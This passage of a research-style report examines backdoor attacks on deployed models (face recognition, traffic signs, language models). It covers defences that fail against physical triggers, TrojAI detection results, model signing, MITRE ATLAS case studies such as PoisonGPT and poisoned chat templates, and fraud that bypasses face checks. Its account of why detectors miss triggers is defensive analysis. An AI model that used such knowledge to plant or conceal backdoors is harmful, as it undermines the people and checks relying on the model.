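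### Defences against everyday objects

Wenger and colleagues also tested four defences against their sunglasses, sticker and bandana triggers. Besides activation clustering and STRIP, they tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change to the input that leads the model to one label, and Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers among the activations. The table gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected. For the other three defences, it gives the share of poisoned photographs they identified, averaged over ten target people.

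| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, so a defender who deleted everything it flagged would lose a larger share of the clean ones than of the poisoned photographs. Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures found and retraining the model lowered the attack's success by less than 2%.

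Each defence relies on an assumption that can fail when the trigger is a real object. Activation clustering works only if the trigger activates different neurons from an ordinary face. Wenger and colleagues found that the activations overlapped considerably, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86, probably because the networks had already learned to represent things like glasses and scarves. STRIP works only if the trigger remains visible after the image is blended with another. A bright square of pixels remains visible, but a bandana fades into the other picture, and the predictions vary as they would for a person without the trigger.

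Neural Cleanse is designed to find small triggers, which explains why it missed the bandana. Size alone cannot explain why it also missed the tattoos in all ten models, since they are about as small as the earrings.

The amount of poison may also have contributed to the failure of activation clustering, which relies on poisoned photographs being the minority in the target's group. The training set held about 430 clean photographs of ten people, and poisoned ones made up a quarter of the total. The group under the target's name therefore held roughly 140 poisoned photographs and 43 clean ones, making it about three quarters poisoned. An attacker who poisoned fewer photographs might be easier to catch, but would also have a less reliable backdoor.

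Wenger and colleagues did not test pruning, because the defender in their scenario has no trusted pictures. Their experiment is strong evidence against relying on these four methods for a camera at a door, but a method designed for real objects might still work.

### Naming the trigger in a face model

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, look for a trigger that a person could wear, rather than any pattern of pixels. They collected pictures of 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches in various colours. The search has two stages.

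In the first, the program computes a raw pattern v that makes the model f assign the target label t to clean faces x when it is added to them:

min over v of: average over x of ℓ(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · |v|

As in Neural Cleanse, the first term makes the pattern effective and the last keeps it small. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth patches over scattered dots.

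The raw pattern usually looks like a coloured smudge. In the second stage, the program moves and resizes each accessory to match the smudge as closely as possible. It then pastes the accessory onto clean faces in that position and counts how many the model gives the target label. The accessories with the highest counts are the suspected triggers.

Raj and colleagues trained 50 models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. They compared their method with brute force, which pastes every accessory at many positions and sizes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of models for which the first five suspected triggers included an object of the right type and colour.

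| Test | Two-stage search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 50 accessories | 74% | 56% |
| 50 accessories and 101 unrelated objects | 68% | 38% |
| Trigger made of two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

In the main test, 74% is 37 models, compared with 28 models at 56%. The advantage grows with the number of objects, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will choose. The third row covers only ten models, so 20% is two successes.

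If an investigator correctly identifies the trigger as green sunglasses, a guard can look out for them, and an engineer can photograph people wearing them, label the pictures correctly and retrain the model. Even a wrong guess may help with retraining, since the best guess triggered the backdoor in most of the faces for 92% of the models.

The method is much less useful as a routine check. The figures above assume that the defender already knows the target label. Raj and colleagues also tested whether they could tell if a model had a backdoor, using 10 clean and 10 poisoned models. They report detecting 94% of the poisoned models, but they also flagged half of the clean ones. (A single run on ten models cannot give 94%, so the figure is presumably an average.) At these rates, if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would have one. The researchers suggest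 that the false alarms reveal unintended weaknesses in clean models, which may be true but would not help a buyer decide which supplier to distrust.

The search also depends on the defender's list of accessories. In these tests, the attackers used the same five types of object as the defender, and the search would not have checked for a tattoo or a piece of tape. All the triggers were pictures pasted onto stored images of faces. The models were classifiers with a fixed list of names, so the method would need changes before it could examine the extractors in modern systems.

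### The closing findings of TrojAI

The largest effort to test such methods was the US government's TrojAI programme. Independent testers trained large sets of clean and backdoored models and kept some secret so that research teams could not tune their detectors to them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that detection is feasible but that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone.

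Two kinds of detector worked, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but needs a collection of similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, reconstructs a possible trigger from the model, and it worked better on larger models. The best trigger inversion methods achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classification, and 0.93 and 0.96 on object detection. AUC here is the chance of rating a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one.

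These scores come from models much like those the teams had practised on. Detectors often did worse on models from another round, and they were sensitive to details of a model's training, such as the learning rate. Some clean models also raised false alarms because they had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass.

A backdoor whose trigger sometimes fails can be harder to detect. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, in the worst case the detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference. This matters for devices because an unreliable trigger is still useful to someone alone with a stolen phone, who can try again when it fails.

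To measure repairs, the programme used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before)

If a repair lowers attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 76%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For models without a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so fidelity still falls if the repair lowers their accuracy.

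In a test on traffic sign models, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, and models that had never had a backdoor were only 51% accurate. A method that examines each input and rejects suspicious ones scored 0.79. A version that corrects the model's activations instead of rejecting the input did best, although Reese and colleagues give its score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

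A device owner could not easily use the last two methods. They rely on a second network that compares the activations for a new picture with those for 300 reference pictures. Training this network required 288 traffic sign models, half of them with known backdoors. When the reference pictures came from a different source, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%.

Reese and colleagues describe most repairs as rules of thumb that attackers can easily break if they know them, and call for methods with mathematical guarantees. They also recommend counting the memory and computation that a defence needs. One of their suggestions, which suits connected devices well, is to run a filter that needs little computation on the device to set suspicious inputs aside, then have a larger computer examine them later and correct the model. The programme did not cover speech models, so its results offer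 little guidance on voice checks.

### Signed models, updates and other ordinary security

The final report advises organisations to combine checks on data and models with ordinary computer security, rather than rely on any single safeguard. Several ordinary measures can be used without knowing the trigger.

In model signing, the signature covers a hash, a short number computed from the whole model file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The manufacturer can also sign the list of training data, the training code and the output of the converter. If someone later finds a backdoor, these signed records help show where it entered and which products contain it.

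Verified updates apply the same check to every new version. The device should also refuse a version older than the one it has. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an older model that has a known backdoor but a valid signature.

| Entry point | Ordinary measure that helps | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Signed records of where the data came from | Bad examples from an approved source |
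| Outsourced training | Signed delivery, which identifies the trainer | A dishonest trainer |
| Downloaded model | Publisher's signature, which exposes an altered copy | A dishonest publisher |
| Federated learning | Registered devices that sign their updates | A genuine device with poisoned data |
| Dormant backdoor before quantisation | None of these, unless the manufacturer also tests the converted model | A trigger that the tests miss |
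| Tampered converter | Signed conversion software | A compromise at the tool's maker |
| Replaced model file or update | Signed models and verified updates | A stolen key, or a backdoor already in the signed file |
| Flipped bits | None while the model is running | Vulnerable memory shared with an attacker's program |
| Disguised face at enrolment | Supervised enrolment | A dishonest supervisor, or tampering that looks normal, such as a flickering lamp |

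Signing the model file almost completely prevents attackers from replacing it, and takes little computation even on a small device, which only has to compute one hash and check one signature. Signing does little against backdoors introduced through data or training, so those stages need other technical defences. The manufacturer also has the most information at those stages, so it makes sense to run the searches that need the most computation then, on both the original model and the converted one.

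A second authentication factor limits the damage from a backdoor, however it got into the model. If a payment also requires a PIN, a trigger that fools the face check is not enough. The second factor has to go through a separate check. Adding voice recognition to face recognition, for example, would add little protection if the same supplier had trained both models. This protection works only where someone has to prove their identity. A car that reads road signs needs an independent sensor instead, and a recommendation system has to rely on checks of its data and results.

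## Whether deployed systems have been attacked

How useful these defences are depends partly on whether anyone attacks real devices with backdoors. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). The July 2026 release has 68 case studies. MITRE labels 18 of them incidents and 50 exercises, which are mostly attacks by researchers and security teams. None of the 18 incidents involves a model that had learned to respond to a trigger.

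That result is limited because ATLAS collects case studies rather than counting attacks, and none of the cases involves a car or a shop's recommendations. The result also does not cover vehicle recalls, court records or press reports. Recalls would be hard to interpret anyway, because a car that misreads a sign after a trigger looks much like a car with a badly trained model.

### Incidents, exercises and their labels

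The table shows the case studies closest to the subject.

| Case | MITRE's label | What happened | Backdoor in a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Incident | Fraudsters fed video into a face check | No |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Incident | Someone submitted misleading malware samples | No, poisoning without a trigger |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Incident | Researchers got into the company's code and found storage keys | No |
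| ID.me, 2020–2021 | Incident | One man used forged licences and wigs | No |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Incident | Criminals sold a deepfake tool | No |
| Model files on Hugging Face, 2025 | Incident | The files ran malicious code when someone loaded them | No |
| *DeepPayload*, 2021 | Exercise | Researchers altered the models in Android apps | Yes |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Exercise | Researchers published a language model that gave a false fact | Closer to targeted poisoning |
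| Poisoned chat templates, 2025 | Exercise | Researchers hid a trigger in the text template stored with a model | In the model file, but not in the weights |

MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. Its *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in research, "demonstrated" as having worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" as having been used by a real attacker in an incident. In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates both changing a model's weights and adding parts to its structure as "demonstrated", and hiding malware in a model file as "realized".

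Two of the ratings are easy to misread. Training data poisoning is rated "realized", but the category includes poisoning without a trigger, such as the VirusTotal case. The category "Manipulate AI Model" is also rated "realized", although only one of its four subtypes, hiding malware, has that rating.

An "incident" is not always a crime. The people who got into Clearview's code were security researchers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 26* describes a mask that the Vietnamese security firm Bkav made to fool Apple's Face ID, so it would count as a product test here.

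The word "backdoor" can also mislead. One ATLAS incident concerns SesameOp, a "backdoor" that Microsoft found in 2025, which was an ordinary malicious program that received its orders through an OpenAI service. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud Systems* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoor attacks among the threats "observed in real-world settings", but its abstract does not name a case.

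A demonstration can also be mistaken for an attack on a real system. NCC Group's *Machine Learning 102* (2023) shows how poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a simplified face authentication system that the company built. It compares this system to one on trial at the Detroit and Atlanta airports, but the company did not attack the airports' system.

### Fraud against face checks

The largest face recognition fraud in ATLAS began in 2018, when two people in China deceived the face check of Shanghai's tax office. MITRE describes these steps:

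1. They bought personal details and high-resolution photographs of faces on an online black market.
2. They used the details to register accounts in the tax system.
3. They bought cheap modified phones and installed a virtual camera, an app that passes a stored video to other apps as if it came from the lens.
4. They used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces blinked.
5. They played the videos to the face check and logged in as the victims.
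6. They sent invoices through the tax system in the name of a shell company.

The scheme brought in $77 million. It exploited the fact that the service accepted whatever picture the phone supplied. The face matcher correctly matched the victim's face to the victim's record. MITRE calls the scheme an "adversarial attack" in a fact sheet, but the term applies only in the broad sense that someone attacked the system, because the fraudsters did not compute an adversarial example or change a model.

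The ID.me fraud needed even less technology. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California. He forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig for the selfie. Here too the face matcher worked correctly, because the selfie and the licence showed the same man. The check failed because it accepted a forged document. He obtained at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison.

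ProKYC is a tool for defeating the "know your customer" checks that financial companies carry out when someone opens an account. It creates a false identity document and a deepfake video of the matching face. Cato Networks, a security company, found it on sale to criminals in 2024. The sale is evidence of a market for such tools, but MITRE's description does not include a number of victims.

In a similar case, a team at the company iProov combined face-swapping software with a virtual camera and got past liveness checks on phones. This was an exercise in a test environment, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

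Printed images are sometimes enough to fool face recognition. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government staff in Wenzhou who wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026) reports that printed photographs could fool the face unlock on 21 phone models. Both are entries in an automated monitor that uses AI to summarise news, so they are weaker sources than a technical report. The phone entry describes a weakness but does not identify a thief who used it.

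All of these methods are forms of spoofing or document fraud, so a search for backdoors in the models would find nothing.

### Malicious model files

Hugging Face is a public site where developers share models. Some of the files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a pickle file can run a program.

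The security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell when loaded, which connected the victim's computer to the attacker's and let the attacker run commands on it. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them because it needed to read a file to the end, and the attackers had apparently damaged the files on purpose so that the malicious part ran before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner, but MITRE warns that other malicious pickle files may still get through.

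The reverse shell is malicious program code, not a learned backdoor, because copying only the model's weights would leave it behind. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research group, describes a related demonstration in which researchers from HiddenLayer hid ransomware in a copy of the image network ResNet18. A company that used such a file in a door camera could lose its data, but the model would not have learned to let an intruder in.

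Malicious code hidden in a model file probably suits most criminals better than a learned backdoor. The code runs as soon as someone loads the file, gives the attacker control of the whole computer, and works even if the model doesn't. A learned backdoor is useful only once the model is in a product that the attacker can reach, and even then it only produces a wrong output.

The known cases may still understate how common learned backdoors are, because malware scanners tend to miss changes to a model, as they did with the altered apps in *DeepPayload*. Safer file formats, which hold only numbers and descriptions of them, prevent malicious code hidden in a model file from running, but they don't remove a learned backdoor, because it is stored in the model's weights.

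Attackers have also compromised software that developers use to train models. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular training library. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the malicious package instead of the real component. Such code could in principle have altered the models that the victims trained, but MITRE reports only that it exposed sensitive information from their machines.

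### Two ways to read a thin record

Criminals may have little use for backdoors because simpler methods work. The Shanghai fraudsters used photographs and modified phones, and the man in the ID.me case used wigs. With FIBA's printed patches, researchers could make strangers pass as one insider on commercial face services without changing a model. Nassi and colleagues made a Tesla brake by projecting a picture.

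Another ATLAS incident fits this explanation. In 2022, Norton's researchers examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Criminals had altered company logos by hand and fooled the model that recognises them, with no sign of the elaborate calculations common in research. Other parts of the detector still caught the pages.

The alternative explanation is that some backdoors are in use and nobody has noticed. Fraud leaves missing money, a reverse shell contains code that a scanner can read, and surveillance cameras recorded the staff in Wenzhou. A learned backdoor may leave no such trace, and when someone uses the trigger, the result can look like an ordinary mistake. Face recognition makes such mistakes without an attacker. In one case in the AI Incident Database, false matches in Buenos Aires led to police checks.

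Victims may also choose not to disclose attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes an arrangement for sharing AI incident reports in protected, anonymised form. This encourages companies to report, but it also means the public case studies may be incomplete.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can prove. Suppose that someone notices and publishes each backdoor attack with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all stay out of the public record is

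(1 − d)ⁿ

Assume, for illustration, that each attack has a 5% chance of being discovered. The chance that all of them stay hidden is then 60% for ten attacks but only 0.6% for a hundred. The thin record of attacks is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread use but poor evidence against a few careful attacks. If the chance of discovery were 0.1%, even a hundred attacks would probably all stay hidden.

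Independent tests of models from cameras, phones and cars already on sale would provide better evidence. Finding no backdoors would support the first explanation. However, if a hypothetical audit of 500 randomly chosen models found none, using a detector that catches 90% of backdoors, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about one backdoored model in 150. Real detectors do worse on unfamiliar models, so the true limit would be higher.

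Advertisements can also provide evidence. Tools such as ProKYC suggest that criminals are paying to get around models without backdoors. Offers of backdoored models, or of secret triggers for a named product, would be evidence of backdoor attacks, as would the prosecution of an insider who had poisoned training data.

Operators could also keep the face images from disputed logins and run them through a second model from another supplier. If the two models disagreed mainly when people wore the same unusual glasses, an investigator would have good reason to test the glasses as a trigger. If the disputed images were deepfakes that both models accepted, ordinary fraud would be more likely than a backdoor.

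### Four conditions in sequence

For a backdoor attack to succeed, the attacker has to gain access to the model or its training, the backdoor has to survive updates and conversion, the trigger has to work in front of the sensor, and no second check may stop the result. The overall chance is the product

P = P(access) × P(survival) × P(trigger works) × P(no check stops it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have held. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates of real risk. Each row describes one determined attacker.

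| Setting | Access | Survival | Trigger works | No check stops it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office door without a PIN | 10% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 3.4% |
| Payment app with a PIN | 2% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Car with an independent emergency brake | 2% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.18% |
| Shop recommendations | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 6.0% |

Recommendation comes out highest because access is easiest there. The door shows how the overall figure changes when one condition does:

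- A PIN that cuts the last factor from 80% to 10% lowers the total from 3.4% to 0.4%.
- Three attempts instead of one raise the trigger's chance from 60% to 1 − 0.4³ = 94%, and the total to 5.2%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a trigger that fails on one person's face may keep failing.
- If the attacker is the company that supplies the model, access is certain and the total is 34%.

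Experiments give some guidance on the last three factors, but almost none on access. If the chance of access to the door's model were between 0.1% and 10%, the total would range from 0.03% to 3.4%. Measuring the trigger more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

Several ATLAS cases suggest that attackers could gain access to training data or models fairly easily. The Clearview repository held keys to storage with 70,000 video samples, and MITRE notes that someone with access to training data could make the model misclassify faces. In a 2023 exercise, Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed registries of ready-to-run software. They held over 1,000 AI models, and about 70% of the registries let outsiders write to them. In 2025, Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks research team, showed that an attacker can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a malicious model under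 the old address. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues then supplied the malicious model.

MITRE did not report that anyone planted a learned backdoor in any of these cases. The cases show that the first condition can hold, but not that attackers then go on to meet the other three.

The table also doesn't show the risk shared by devices that run the same model. If a manufacturer puts one model into 100,000 cameras, an attacker needs access only once. The average risk per camera may be the same as with separate models, but the likely outcomes are that either none of the cameras is backdoored or all 100,000 are.

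### What the rules require

Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish a model's robustness from governance, the rules and standards that require organisations to check it. Such rules can force a manufacturer to look for problems that a buyer cannot find, though they do not make a model safe on their own.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which NCC Group highlighted when the law was still a draft, addresses these attacks. The final text requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or require a particular method of searching for backdoors.

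These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 15 also covers fewer of these systems than its wording suggests. As adopted in 2024, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person. It excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, as phones and payment apps do. It also exempts AI that detects financial fraud and does not include ordinary shop recommendations. For cars, the Act mostly defers to separate laws on vehicle approval.

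The main cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation 155. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity over a vehicle's whole life, including risks from suppliers. The manufacturer must also assess the risks of each vehicle type, test its protections, and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks. These duties are broad enough to cover a poisoned perception model from a supplier, but the regulation does not specify a test for one.

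NIST's 2025 taxonomy is more specific about backdoors but has no legal force. It covers cleaning training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting finished models. Because these defences have limits, NIST advises organisations to manage the remaining risk in other ways.

Regulation 155 may eventually improve the record of attacks on cars, because manufacturers must report the results of their monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. But the authority does not have to publish those reports, and manufacturers can report a backdoor only if their monitoring lets them distinguish it from an ordinary error.
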